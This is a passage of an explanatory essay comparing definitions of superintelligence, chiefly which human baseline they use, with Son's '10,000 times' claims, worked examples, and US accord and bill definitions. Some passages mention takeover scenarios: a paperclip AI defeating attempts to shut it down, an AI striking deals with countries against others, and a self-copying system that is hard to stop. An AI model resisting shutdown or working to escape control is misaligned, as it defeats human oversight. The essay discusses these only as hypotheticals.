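These differences affect what Suleyman has promised. When Bloomberg asked, he agreed to hold back a superintelligence tool until he was confident that people could control it. In the same interview he said that medicine would probably be the first use of superintelligence and that clinical trials of Microsoft's diagnostic system would begin soon. If a diagnostic system counts as superintelligence, the promise already applies to it. If only a system better than all humans combined counts, Microsoft could release many powerful products before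 the promise applied. Suleyman argues in his essay that specialised systems are easier to control, which may be why he saw no tension between the promise and the trials.

### If humanity acted together

Comparing AI with all humans combined makes the most sense for judging who would win a conflict. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) retells a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. People try to shut it down and fail because it is far smarter than "humanity combined". If the AI were only smarter than any one person, the story would also need to show how it defeated everyone together.

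Musk made a similar argument to The Economist. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are. This comparison works better for groups than for individuals. One unarmed person in a forest has little power over a troop of chimpanzees. People decide what happens to chimpanzees through guns, farms and governments, which took many people many generations to develop. By the same reasoning, an AI would have to surpass what people can do together.

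Suleyman writes in his essay that keeping superintelligence under control is a job for all of humanity, "together, all the time", including every company, start-up and government. If he is right, all humans combined may also be the right baseline, because the question is whether a system could outwit all of them at once.

There is also an economic argument. On stage in Saudi Arabia, Schmidt said that solving every problem humans can't solve would have infinite value. He didn't mean this literally, but the argument has some merit. An AI as good as the best chemist would save a drug company the cost of hiring chemists, while one that could do what all chemists working together could not might find a cure that the company would never have found by hiring more people.

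### Humanity is not one mind

The obvious objection to this baseline is that humanity never pools all its intelligence. In 2015 two teams at the CERN laboratory published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, which was a record for physics at the time but fewer than one person in a million. Most human thinking goes into private matters such as what to cook or how to fix a car, and much of the rest goes into working against other people. Adding together the intelligence of two lawyers on opposite sides of a case, for example, counts effort that largely cancels out.

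An AI could therefore beat humanity as it is without being able to beat an ideally united one. It might make a deal with one country that feared another, or with a company that wanted an advantage over its competitors. Suleyman describes a related problem, that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster than careful developers.

The objection can go too far, because countries sometimes cooperate against a common threat. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox during the Cold War. But the intensified campaign took more than ten years, and a superintelligence, unlike a virus, might study its opponents' plans and offer some of them a better deal.

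Until AI can supply its own energy, a system could be smarter than all humans combined and still depend on a few thousand engineers to keep it running. AI runs in data centres that need a lot of electricity, and people operate the power stations. Schmidt has called electricity AI's natural limit. He has also imagined a future AI that finds humans too slow at building fusion reactors and designs its own source of energy, though he called this science fiction.

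Forecasters would also struggle to tell when AI had reached this bar. Suppose that in 2031 AI writes far more software than all the world's programmers, while thousands of cancer researchers still understand tumours better than any AI does. Musk could say that the software proved his forecast right, and a critic could disagree because of the cancer research. The bar is also hard to compare with the 10,000 times one human that Son has talked about. If intelligence is simply added up, 8 billion people far exceed Son's figure, yet many people would think his figure was more extravagant.

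## Many times smarter than a human

Since 2017, Masayoshi Son has used the number 10,000 to describe superintelligence, in different speeches as an IQ score, a multiple of all humankind's intelligence, or a multiple of one person's. Kurzweil and Musk have used even larger figures. A multiple is meaningful, and more exact than "far" or "greatly", only if intelligence can be measured in units.

### Son's figures

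In *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution*, a letter in SoftBank's annual report, Son (2023) expected AI to reach "at least 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence" within a few decades. That October, according to AP, he told a conference in Tokyo that AGI would "surpass the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times in 10 years".

Accounts of what he said there about ASI differ. *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a school newsletter from Kita City, Tokyo, reported that he put ASI at 10,000 times humankind's total intelligence, ten years after AGI. Reuters reported 10,000 times "human intelligence", which could mean one person's. The newsletter's version is probably right, because it matches his letter of three months earlier.

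At SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in June 2024, Son seemed to compare AI with individual humans. Newsio (2024), reprinting a CNBC report, says he predicted AGI one to ten times smarter than humans and ASI 10,000 times smarter than any human genius. Other outlets described the baseline differently. Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) described it as "human capabilities", and The Japan Times (2024) referred to AI thousands of times smarter than "any human". In *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, Daniel (2024) gave the baseline as the most intelligent person on the planet, though the headline mentions only "a human". Son was speaking Japanese and CNBC relied on a live translation, which may explain some of these differences.

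Son's own letter, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), dated the day of the meeting, is not much clearer. In it he predicted ASI "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans". Elsewhere he made the comparison with "human wisdom", which may be short for the "sum of humankind's wisdom" he had spoken of in Tokyo. But he wrote that AGI would "only be as great as any human genius", so he had certainly lowered the bar for AGI.

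| Occasion | AGI | ASI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, letter | No multiple | At least 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence, in a few decades |
| October 2023, Tokyo | 10 times humankind's total, within 10 years | 10,000 times humankind's total, in 20 years |
| June 2024, shareholders' meeting | 1 to 10 times a human, in 3 to 5 years | 10,000 times a human or a genius, in about 10 years |
| October 2024, Riyadh | No multiple | 10,000 times a human brain, by 2035 |
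| December 2025, Seoul | No multiple | 10,000 times "us" |
| June 2026, shareholders' meeting | No multiple | 10,000 times a human |

The Riyadh figure comes from Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024), and the Seoul figure from AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025). The figure in the last row comes from a paraphrase in Reuters' *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026), which presents it as Son's definition of ASI, while the other figures are forecasts.

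### Eight million times

If intelligence adds up across people and an average person counts as one unit, humankind has about 8 billion units. The AGI that Son predicted in October 2023 would have 80 billion, and the ASI he described in June 2024 would have 10,000. His earlier AGI would be 8 million times as intelligent as his later ASI, although he ranked ASI far above AGI both times. If the later baseline was a genius, and a genius counts as ten ordinary people, the AGI would still be 800,000 times as intelligent as the ASI.

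This result assumes that people's intelligence can be added together, which is doubtful for the reasons in the previous section. But Son offered no other way of combining it, and "ten times the total" is meaningless without one. His 2023 AGI would rank below his 2024 ASI only if all of humankind together were less than 1,000 times as intelligent as one person. Someone who thinks a group is not much more intelligent than its smartest members might accept that.

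His dates are also misleading without the baseline. In October 2023 he expected ASI in about 2043, and eight months later he expected it in about 2034. If he had switched the baseline from all of humankind to one human, he had lowered it by a factor of 8 billion. That change alone might explain the nine-year shift, even if he had not become more optimistic about AI.

### The goldfish

In Tokyo, Son illustrated the number by comparing humans with goldfish. Kita City quotes him as saying that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human, so in 20 years people would compare to AI as goldfish now compare to people. He made the same comparison when speaking to South Korea's president in Seoul.

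Son's claim that a human has 10,000 times as many neurons as a goldfish is plausible, since a human brain has about 86 billion and 8.6 million is a reasonable number for a small fish. But neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and Son said in the same speech that intelligence also depends on learning. The ratio also compares one fish with one person. That fits an ASI 10,000 times as intelligent as a human, but in 2023 Son was predicting one 10,000 times as intelligent as everybody.

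Son was using the figure of 10,000 long before he made the goldfish comparison, so he probably chose the goldfish to fit the number. In February 2017 he told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that within 30 years a single computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. His reasoning, according to Total Telecom (2017), was that the number of transistors in a processor would pass the number of neurons in a brain, which he put at 30 billion, by 2018, and would be 30 times greater in 30 years. A thirtyfold lead in transistors doesn't yield an IQ of 10,000 by any obvious calculation, and a transistor does much less than a neuron.

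### Kurzweil and Musk

Kurzweil told The Guardian in 2024 that people will expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He expects them to connect their brains to computers, so his forecast compares enhanced humans as well as machines with a baseline of today's unassisted humans.

An older forecast of Kurzweil's, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses an explicit unit, calculations per second. He assumed that a brain performs 10^16, which gives 10^26 for ten billion people. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars a year would then buy a billion times as much, so he described the machine intelligence created in 2045 as a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence.

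This is a valid ratio of computing power, but it may not be a ratio of intelligence. A chess program running on a computer twice as fast plays somewhat better, but people wouldn't say it understands chess twice as well.

At an event for start-up founders in June 2025, Musk predicted that human intelligence would eventually make up less than 1% of all intelligence. If people have 1% of the total and AI has the other 99%, AI has 99 times as much as all people combined. Counting each of 8 billion people as one unit, AI would have 792 billion units. That is about 79 million times Son's 10,000, although "less than 1%" sounds more modest.

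### Why IQ can't be multiplied

We can say that one plank is twice as long as another because length has a unit and a true zero, the point at which there is no length. The Celsius scale has a unit but no true zero, since 0°C is only the freezing point of water, so a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

IQ scores can't show how many times smarter one person is than another. Psychologists rank people by how well they do on a test, then convert the ranks to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores 130 has done better than about 98% of people, but isn't necessarily 1.3 times as intelligent as the average person, because the scale's average and standard deviation are arbitrary. If psychologists had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same performance would score 700, which is 1.4 times the average.

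*Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported Son's Barcelona prediction as an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human. Even if IQ scores could be meaningfully divided, Son's predicted score of 10,000 would be only 100 times the average of 100.

An IQ of 10,000 is also far outside what the scale can measure. The top person in a population of 8 billion would score about 195, close to the 200 that Son gave for the greatest geniuses, according to Inverse. A score of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve the odds against it are a number with more than 94,000 digits.

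Early IQ scores were quotients. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have to perform like a typical thousand-year-old. Psychologists gave up this method, which fails for adults because a typical 60-year-old doesn't score twice as high as a typical 30-year-old.

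Some margins make sense even on a scale with no true zero. The AI Futures Project's "twice the gap" multiplies the difference between two people, which works on any scale with equal steps, just as a temperature rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10.

Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence, a weighted average of reward over all computable tasks, runs from 0, for an agent that earns no reward on any task, to a maximum of 1. An AI could score 10,000 times as high as a human, Son's multiple, only if the human scored less than 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a human's score, so Son's multiple might be impossible even on the best-known formal measure.

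### Multiples that have units

Speed, number of instances, output and cost all have units and true zeros, so multiples of them are meaningful, but "10,000 times a human" means something different for each.

| Unit | What "10,000 times a human" would mean |
|---|---|
| Speed | An hour for a job that takes a professional 10,000 hours, or about five working years |
| Instances | 10,000 copies, each as good as one professional |
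| Output per day | 25 million words translated, if a professional translates 2,500 |
| Cost | Five cents for a report that costs $500 |

The DeepMind report's tenfold lead over its experts is a lead in speed, and none of the four thresholds measures quality. Some of them are also low. In 2016, Google's translation service already produced 4,000 times the output in the table.

A few fields have a unit for measuring quality. In chess, a player with a 400-point rating lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point each. With a 1,600-point lead, the ratio is 10,000 to one. Errors can also be counted, so anyone could check the extraordinary forecast in Son's 2024 letter that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of their present level. About 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads, and if deaths fell in proportion,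 there would be about 120.

Son's slogan is easiest to restate as a number of AI instances. He describes ASI as a network of AGI models that stimulate one another, and in the 2024 letter each AGI is as great as a human genius. If the models' intelligence adds up, "10,000 times smarter than any human genius" means 10,000 AIs, each as capable as a human genius and working at human speed. That would be a formidable research institute, but far smaller and slower than Amodei's "country of geniuses".

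Son clearly means something more ambitious than a group of 10,000 geniuses. According to Longport, an investment platform, he said in an October 2024 interview that ASI would need 200 million chips and $9 trillion, though Longport's summary is weak evidence. That is 20,000 chips and $900 million per genius, and hiring people would be much cheaper. The spending makes sense only if the network could do things that 10,000 separate geniuses couldn't, and we can't tell from the multiple what those things are.

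He has also used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a unit of measure. In July 2025 he estimated that replacing one employee would take about 1,000 agents, according to heise online's *Softbank*. A year later he predicted 100 trillion agents by 2040, The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* reports. At 1,000 agents to an employee, these would do the work of 100 billion people, about 12 times the world's population. This is close to the "ten times humankind" of 2023, though agents will presumably be more capable by 2040, so fewer would be needed to replace a person.

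### What the figures are good for

Son's numbers are easiest to defend as figures of speech. He often gives them to shareholders, who need to understand why SoftBank is betting so much on AI, and few of whom would want an explanation of scoring rules. At the 2024 meeting he argued that AI not much smarter than people wouldn't require anyone to change how they live, whereas ASI would be "a totally different story". "Ten thousand times" conveys this difference briefly, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the true figure is 1,000 or 100,000, or whether one exists.

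Son asked his Tokyo audience whether a goldfish could learn what "abc" means. A goldfish can't follow a lesson in the alphabet, and he wanted his listeners to imagine being equally unable to follow an AI. He expects a larger change than "much better than the best human" suggests, since that phrase brings to mind a more brilliant colleague.

But no one can use these figures to determine whether a given system is superintelligent. If SoftBank announced an AI 10,000 times smarter than a human in 2035, and a critic put the figure at 50, neither could point to a measurement, because neither has said what to measure. Investors can't use the figures to predict earnings either, since an AI 10,000 times smarter than a human might earn 10,000 times a worker's wages, or far more or less. Son has a financial interest in investors' optimism because SoftBank owns most of the chip designer Arm and a large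 stake in OpenAI.

SoftBank has also described ASI without a multiple. In December 2023 its news site, SoftBank News (2023), defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "for every task and problem". Son's 2025 letter, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, describes ASI as AI that "surpasses the human brain". Both definitions are vague about which humans they mean, but neither requires measuring how many times smarter the AI is.

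In June 2026, Reuters reported that Son defines ASI as 10,000 times smarter than a human. On the same day, he published another letter, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), which gave no multiple. He wrote that ASI "must not be defined by cognitive capability alone" and should be "guided by wisdom", in harmony with human reason and morality. Taken literally, this would exclude a cruel AI, even one 10,000 times smarter than a human. Most other definitions would count that AI as a superintelligence, and people who worry about superintelligence have machines like it in mind.

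## Which definitions agree and which conflict

People who describe superintelligence disagree about almost everything a definition has to specify. The table below compares sixteen wordings from earlier sections, including forecasts and informal tests. It leaves out Amodei's "powerful AI", because he doesn't call it superintelligence, and Suleyman's account of what the industry means by the word, because the other wordings can be used to check it.

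| Speaker, date and type | Which humans | Which tasks | Margin | Conditions | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2021, definition | Best in each domain | Any task humans could do in 2021 | None | Humans of 2021; AI has seven days to learn | Who judges that a consensus exists |
| OpenAI, 2023, forecast | Experts for skill, a large corporation for output | Most domains | None | None | One system or many |
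| Morris and colleagues, 2023, definition | Every skilled individual | Most cognitive tasks | None | Tools decided task by task | How many tasks "most" means |
| Son, June 2024, forecast | A human or a genius | None given | 10,000 times | None | The unit |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025, definition | "Humans" | Nearly all cognitive tasks | "Vastly" | None | Which humans |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025, definition | Best professional in each field | Every cognitive task | Twice the gap between median and best | Speed and copies, set for earlier milestones | Year of the human baseline |
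| Schmidt, July 2025, definition | The sum of everyone | None given | None | None | How to add people up |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025, definition | Human intelligence | Every kind | None | None | Which humans |
| Altman, August 2025, informal test | OpenAI's research team; Altman himself | AI research; running OpenAI | None | Same chips as the researchers | Whether the researchers may use AI |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025, description | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | None | Individually or together |
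| Suleyman, November 2025, definition | Human performance | All tasks | "Far beyond" | None | Which humans |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, definition | Best in each field | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between median and best | People's present ability; AI has three months to prepare | Which 5% of remote jobs it may fail at |
| Musk, January 2026, forecast | Everyone combined | None given | None | None | How to combine people; one system or many |
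| OpenAI, April 2026, definition | The smartest humans | None given | None | Humans may use AI | Which AI |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026, definition | Large groups of experts | Virtually all tasks | Perhaps ten times as fast | Humans have 2010 technology and ten years | How many exceptions |
| Aguirre, undated, definition | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far" | None | Whose expertise |

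### Does the industry mean "all humans combined"?

Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that superintelligence "in the industry today" means outperforming all humans combined. Of the sixteen wordings, only Schmidt's and Musk's clearly use that baseline, and Musk's forecasts don't contain the word "superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's "all humans" and Aguirre's "collective human expertise" could also mean everyone together. Of the other twelve, six compare AI with individuals, three with a company, a team or a group of experts, and three don't specify which humans.

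Of the ten wordings that come from AI companies or technology executives, the same two use all humans combined as the baseline. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published two descriptions, and none of the four uses that baseline.

Son in 2023 and journalists at Fortune and Techstrong also compared AI with humanity as a whole, though the table does not include these comparisons. Suleyman was therefore describing a real usage, but one that only part of the industry shares.

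The table is not a random sample, so a count of two in sixteen is weak evidence of how common the usage is. The table overrepresents famous people and published English text, and some speakers appear more than once. It includes no Chinese AI company, and engineers may use the word differently in private. But a claim about what the entire industry means by the word is false if several leading companies mean something else.

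The more exact definitions mostly come from researchers and forecasters. Only Metaculus, the AI Futures Project, and Genewein and colleagues specify the year of the human baseline. Forecasters need such details to determine whether a prediction came true, but an executive speaking to investors does not.

### An example with three people

Whether a bigger group of humans is harder to beat depends on how one scores the contest.

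Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are each strong in one subject. Each spends one day on chemistry problems, one on law and one on history. Three AI systems do the same, and the table shows how many problems each contestant solves.

| | Chemistry | Law | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 20 | 20 | 140 |
| Ben | 20 | 100 | 20 | 140 |
| Carla | 20 | 20 | 100 | 140 |
| All three people | 140 | 140 | 140 | 420 |
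| Generalist AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Champion AI | 110 | 110 | 110 | 330 |
| Lopsided AI | 400 | 400 | 90 | 890 |

The Generalist solves 60 problems a day, while each person averages about 47, so it is better overall than any one person. But in every subject, the best person beats it. It could therefore count as superintelligent under a definition that compares averages, but not under one that requires the best score at every task.

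The Champion beats the best person in every subject, but a single copy doesn't beat the three people combined, who solve 140 problems in each subject. When its owner runs a second copy, the two copies together solve 220. The AI is no more capable than before, but it now outperforms everyone combined because its owner has more computers.

A second copy helps only when the copies' results can be added together, as in a test that counts solved problems. If the test were to write the best possible poem, two copies might do no better than one.

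The Lopsided AI solves more than twice as many problems as all three people together, which makes it smarter than all humans combined by total output. But it solves only 90 history problems to Carla's 100, so it isn't the best at every task.

| Bar | Generalist | Champion | Two Champions | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better average than any one person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better than the best person at every task | No | Yes | Yes | No |
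| Better than everyone combined at every task | No | No | Yes | No |
| Better than everyone's grand total | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Being the best at every task and beating everyone's combined total are different standards, and neither is stricter than the other. A single Champion meets only the first, and the Lopsided AI meets only the second.

"All humans combined" is sure to be at least as high a bar as the best individual only if the comparison is task by task and the group does at least as well as its best member on each task. An AI that beats such a group at every task also beats the best person at every task.

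The condition on the group can easily fail. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on the same chemistry problems and settle each answer by majority vote. A right answer needs at least two votes, so at least one must come from Ben or Carla. They each get only 20 right, so the group can't get more than 40. The Generalist, with 60, would beat this group in every subject but lose to the best person in each.

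A well-organised group could also do much better than the table shows. If Ana spent all three days on chemistry, Ben on law and Carla on history, each would solve 300 problems. Their total would rise from 420 to 900 without anyone becoming smarter, slightly more than the Lopsided AI's 890.

### What this means for the definitions

Suleyman describes the industry's bar as a task-by-task comparison, so an AI that meets it must also beat the best human at each task, provided the humans are well organised. Schmidt's "sum of all humans" does not guarantee this, because a system like the Lopsided AI could exceed the sum while doing worse than the best human at some tasks.

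Musk expects AI to surpass any one person several years before it surpasses everyone combined, which he dates to 2030 or 2031. If he is comparing totals both times, that order is right, because one person's total can't exceed everyone's. But AI could surpass everyone's combined total before it is best at every task, which is the kind of superintelligence *AI 2027* describes. Musk's wording therefore doesn't support treating 2030 or 2031 as a late date for that kind of superintelligence.

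Genewein and colleagues come closest to meeting both conditions. They compare scores task by task, and their idealised group, drawn from the whole human population, always does at least as well as its best member. A system that beats this group at a task therefore also beats every individual, provided everyone has the same technology. But they allow a few exceptions, so the system may not be the best at every task.

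DeepMind's definition compares AI with people who have the technology of 2010, which also weakens its connection to OpenAI's. An AI might beat 20,000 biologists who have that technology but lose to one biologist who has today's laboratory equipment and an AI assistant. It would then be a superintelligence by DeepMind's definition but not by OpenAI's.

Requiring a margin can also change which bar is higher. In the example, the median person solves 20 problems in a subject and the best solves 100. If a superintelligence had to exceed the best by twice that gap, it would need to solve 260. An AI that solved 150 in each subject would beat everyone combined, who solve 140, but would not reach 260. With seven more people who each solved 20, everyone combined would solve 280, which is more than 260.

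Some of the definitions imply others. An AI that met Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition would also reach the top level in Levels of AGI, because it would outperform the best person at every cognitive task by a large margin, and the top level only requires outperforming everyone at most of them. An AI that beat the smartest humans whether or not they used AI would also meet a definition that only requires beating them when they work without it, but it might still lose to a specialist who isn't one of them.

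Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although AGI is usually placed below superintelligence. The paper calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans fail this test, so a human-level AI would too. An AI that passed would have every ability that Bostrom gives a superintelligence, including working faster than a person, working as a group and doing what people can't.

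A separate word for each baseline might prevent some confusion. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond the best human brains and "ultraintelligence" for AI that surpasses all human intelligence in quality and quantity and can improve its own design. "Ultraintelligence" is an unfortunate choice, because Good's original "ultraintelligent machine" only had to surpass each person individually.

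### Does the vagueness matter?

Genewein and colleagues raise some of the same questions, including which humans and which tasks a definition should cover, but say that a detailed discussion is beyond the scope of their report. They think their continuous scale of intelligence needs no exact threshold, because they aim to explore how AI might progress beyond human level. Their examples include larger computers, new methods, groups of cooperating AIs and AI that improves itself.

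This is a good reason not to argue about where on the scale superintelligence starts, but it doesn't help with choosing the scale. The Lopsided AI solves 890 problems in total. An AI that solved 297, 297 and 296 would have the same total and the same average, but unlike the Lopsided AI, it would beat the best person in every subject. People who disagree about whether the Lopsided AI is superintelligent are disagreeing about which scale to use, not about an exact threshold.

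Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that although their scale is smooth, a real system's abilities may be uneven. At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible average score over all computable tasks but that no real computer could run. They note that a more specialised system might outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests. The most intelligent agent by their measure could therefore fail a standard that required winning at every task.

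Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a different objection, that most of the definitions of AGI and human-level AI they examined treat intelligence as a property of individuals. Intelligence tests compare one person with another, and AI benchmarks usually score one model working alone. But people often solve problems through firms, universities and other groups. An AI that scored well alone might do badly when it had to negotiate with people or other AIs, and testing it alone would not reveal this.

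This criticism supports including groups in the human baseline, as Bostrom did when he discussed humanity's combined intellectual capability. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that his concept seems "difficult, if not impossible" to turn into a measurement. They want people to treat the choice between rivaling individuals and rivaling groups as an ethical and political one, and they don't claim that building machines to rival groups would be better.

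They don't expect a committee of experts to resolve the disagreement by writing a better definition. They compare "intelligence" to "health", a word we use both to describe people and to judge what is good for them, so people with different values will disagree about which abilities count. They also doubt one shared standard would serve every purpose. A definition that helped researchers track progress might be poor for assessing risks, because it could give equal weight to writing poems and designing weapons.

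There is a good case that no definition of superintelligence is neutral, but some ambiguity is still unhelpful. Two people with the same values can still misunderstand each other if one compares AI with the best lawyer and the other with all lawyers combined. Stating the baseline wouldn't settle which comparison matters more, but it would show them what they disagree about.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and three colleagues want more precision and a different goal. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, rejects generality as a measure because humans aren't general. It argues that people call Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, good at chess because they compare him with other people, and that he is bad at it compared with an ordinary computer program.

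Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have objected to this view, arguing that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both sides may be right, since Musk and Hassabis are describing what a brain could do in principle and the paper is describing what it can do in a lifetime.

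*AI Must Embrace Specialization* requires a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. It says that Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers all computable tasks, isn't feasible because a system with limited energy can't become good at an unlimited number of tasks. The more tasks it covers, the less energy it can spend on each. This argument directly challenges the scale that Genewein and colleagues use, although they say they don't use it literally and suggest limiting it to tasks of human interest.

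The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes in *Human ≠ AGI*, points out that this average gives every problem equal weight. Most of these problems have no pattern to learn and would never arise in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system that is better than humans at every task people care about.

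The paper's alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, judges AI by how fast it learns useful tasks. An AI meets this definition if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". The Lopsided AI would meet the definition for history if it could learn to beat Carla at it, even though it loses to her today.

This definition still doesn't specify which humans the AI must exceed. In the paper's example, the AI must learn to solve more than 20 history problems to beat the median person and more than 100 to beat the best. The paper also sets no time limit for the learning and doesn't specify how to decide which tasks are useful. It answers the complaint that the issue is "merely one of semantics" by saying that semantics are extremely important when a field chooses its goal. That is a fair answer, but it means the gaps in this definition matter too.

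### The word in government documents

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six included Musk, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk and OpenAI use different human baselines, and Zuckerberg's definition doesn't specify one.

The accord doesn't seem to settle which definition to use. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement with four layers of checks: controls within each company, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Neither that account nor the longer quotations in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* define superintelligence.

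The accord can work without one because its commitments cover companies that develop and deploy frontier models, the most advanced AI available. A company can hire an auditor without first deciding whether its model is smarter than all humans combined. The agreement is also voluntary. It suggests the commitments might eventually become law, and legislators would then have to specify which models the law covers.

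Trump signed an executive order the same day, and it does contain a definition. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

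Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* sets out the legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The definition includes no comparison with humans. A spam filter predicts which emails are junk and moves them to another folder, so it would probably count as Super Intelligence.

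MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House has already used "super intelligence" in describing America.gov, an ordinary website that answers questions about government services. If a federal report said that half of American companies used super intelligence, the term would therefore refer to AI in general, not to machines that outperform people.

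The definition may change. The order gave Trump's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new one for federal law. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say whether the public will see the proposal, and no proposal seems to have appeared by the end of November. Only Congress could adopt it. If the new definition had a human baseline, laws that now apply to AI might no longer cover spam filters and many other systems.

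Trump also wants people outside the government to use the term. In late November he said that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make it mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that Trump didn't explain who would have to use it. The commission regulates what public companies tell investors. If the rule applied to those companies' reports, an investor could no longer tell from the word alone whether a company claimed to have built something smarter than people or had bought a chatbot.

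### A ban with a low bar

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence, defined as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". The ban would also cover AI that could easily be modified to do this. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is in committee in both houses of Congress, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

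This is a much lower standard than most in the table. An AI only has to match humans, not beat them, and a "broad range" of domains could leave many out. The summary also doesn't specify which humans. In the three-person example, an AI that solved 20 problems a day in every subject would match the median person in each. A prosecutor might call it a superintelligence, even though it solved only 60 problems in total and everyone else in the contest solved at least 140.

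The Standard describes the ban differently, as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. An AI that equalled people in most fields but surpassed them in none would be illegal under the sponsors' summary but legal under this paraphrase. Casar has since offered a third description in a post of 30 November, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, which calls for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". Whether an AI fits that description depends on safeguards as well as ability. A very capable system could be easy to shut down, while a less capable one that had copied itself onto thousands of computers could be very hard to stop.

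The bill's definition also has an alternative test, which covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This test is closer to comparing AI with everyone combined. It could apply to a system that was much better than people at hacking and strategy but worse at most other things. Yampolskiy similarly argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that an AI needs to be superior in only a few strategic domains to be dangerous. The Lopsided AI might be such a system if chemistry and law mattered more in a conflict than history.

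Legislators can avoid some of these problems by regulating AI systems according to the computing power used to train them, which a company can measure without finding the best human at any task. The same bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. The Standard reports that the bill generally identifies such systems as those trained with at least 10^25 operations.

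But computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in five years a company could match a model that now takes 10^25 operations with about 4 × 10^22, far below the limit. The bill would let the head of the new department adjust the limit annually, but that person would still have to decide how capable an AI should be before the rules apply.

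According to Common Dreams, Amodei's proposals of 30 November might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Regulators would have to define "powerful", but they could enforce the delay without deciding whether the model was smarter than one person or all of them.

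## How the AI systems of 2026 measure up to each bar

Anyone who claims an AI outperforms people needs a human score to compare it with. That score depends on who took the test and how their results are combined.

### Whose score counts as human?

People who tried ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, averaged 60%, but each puzzle was solved by at least two of them. An AI that scored 80% would therefore beat the average test-taker but fall short of the 100% that the test-takers achieved collectively.

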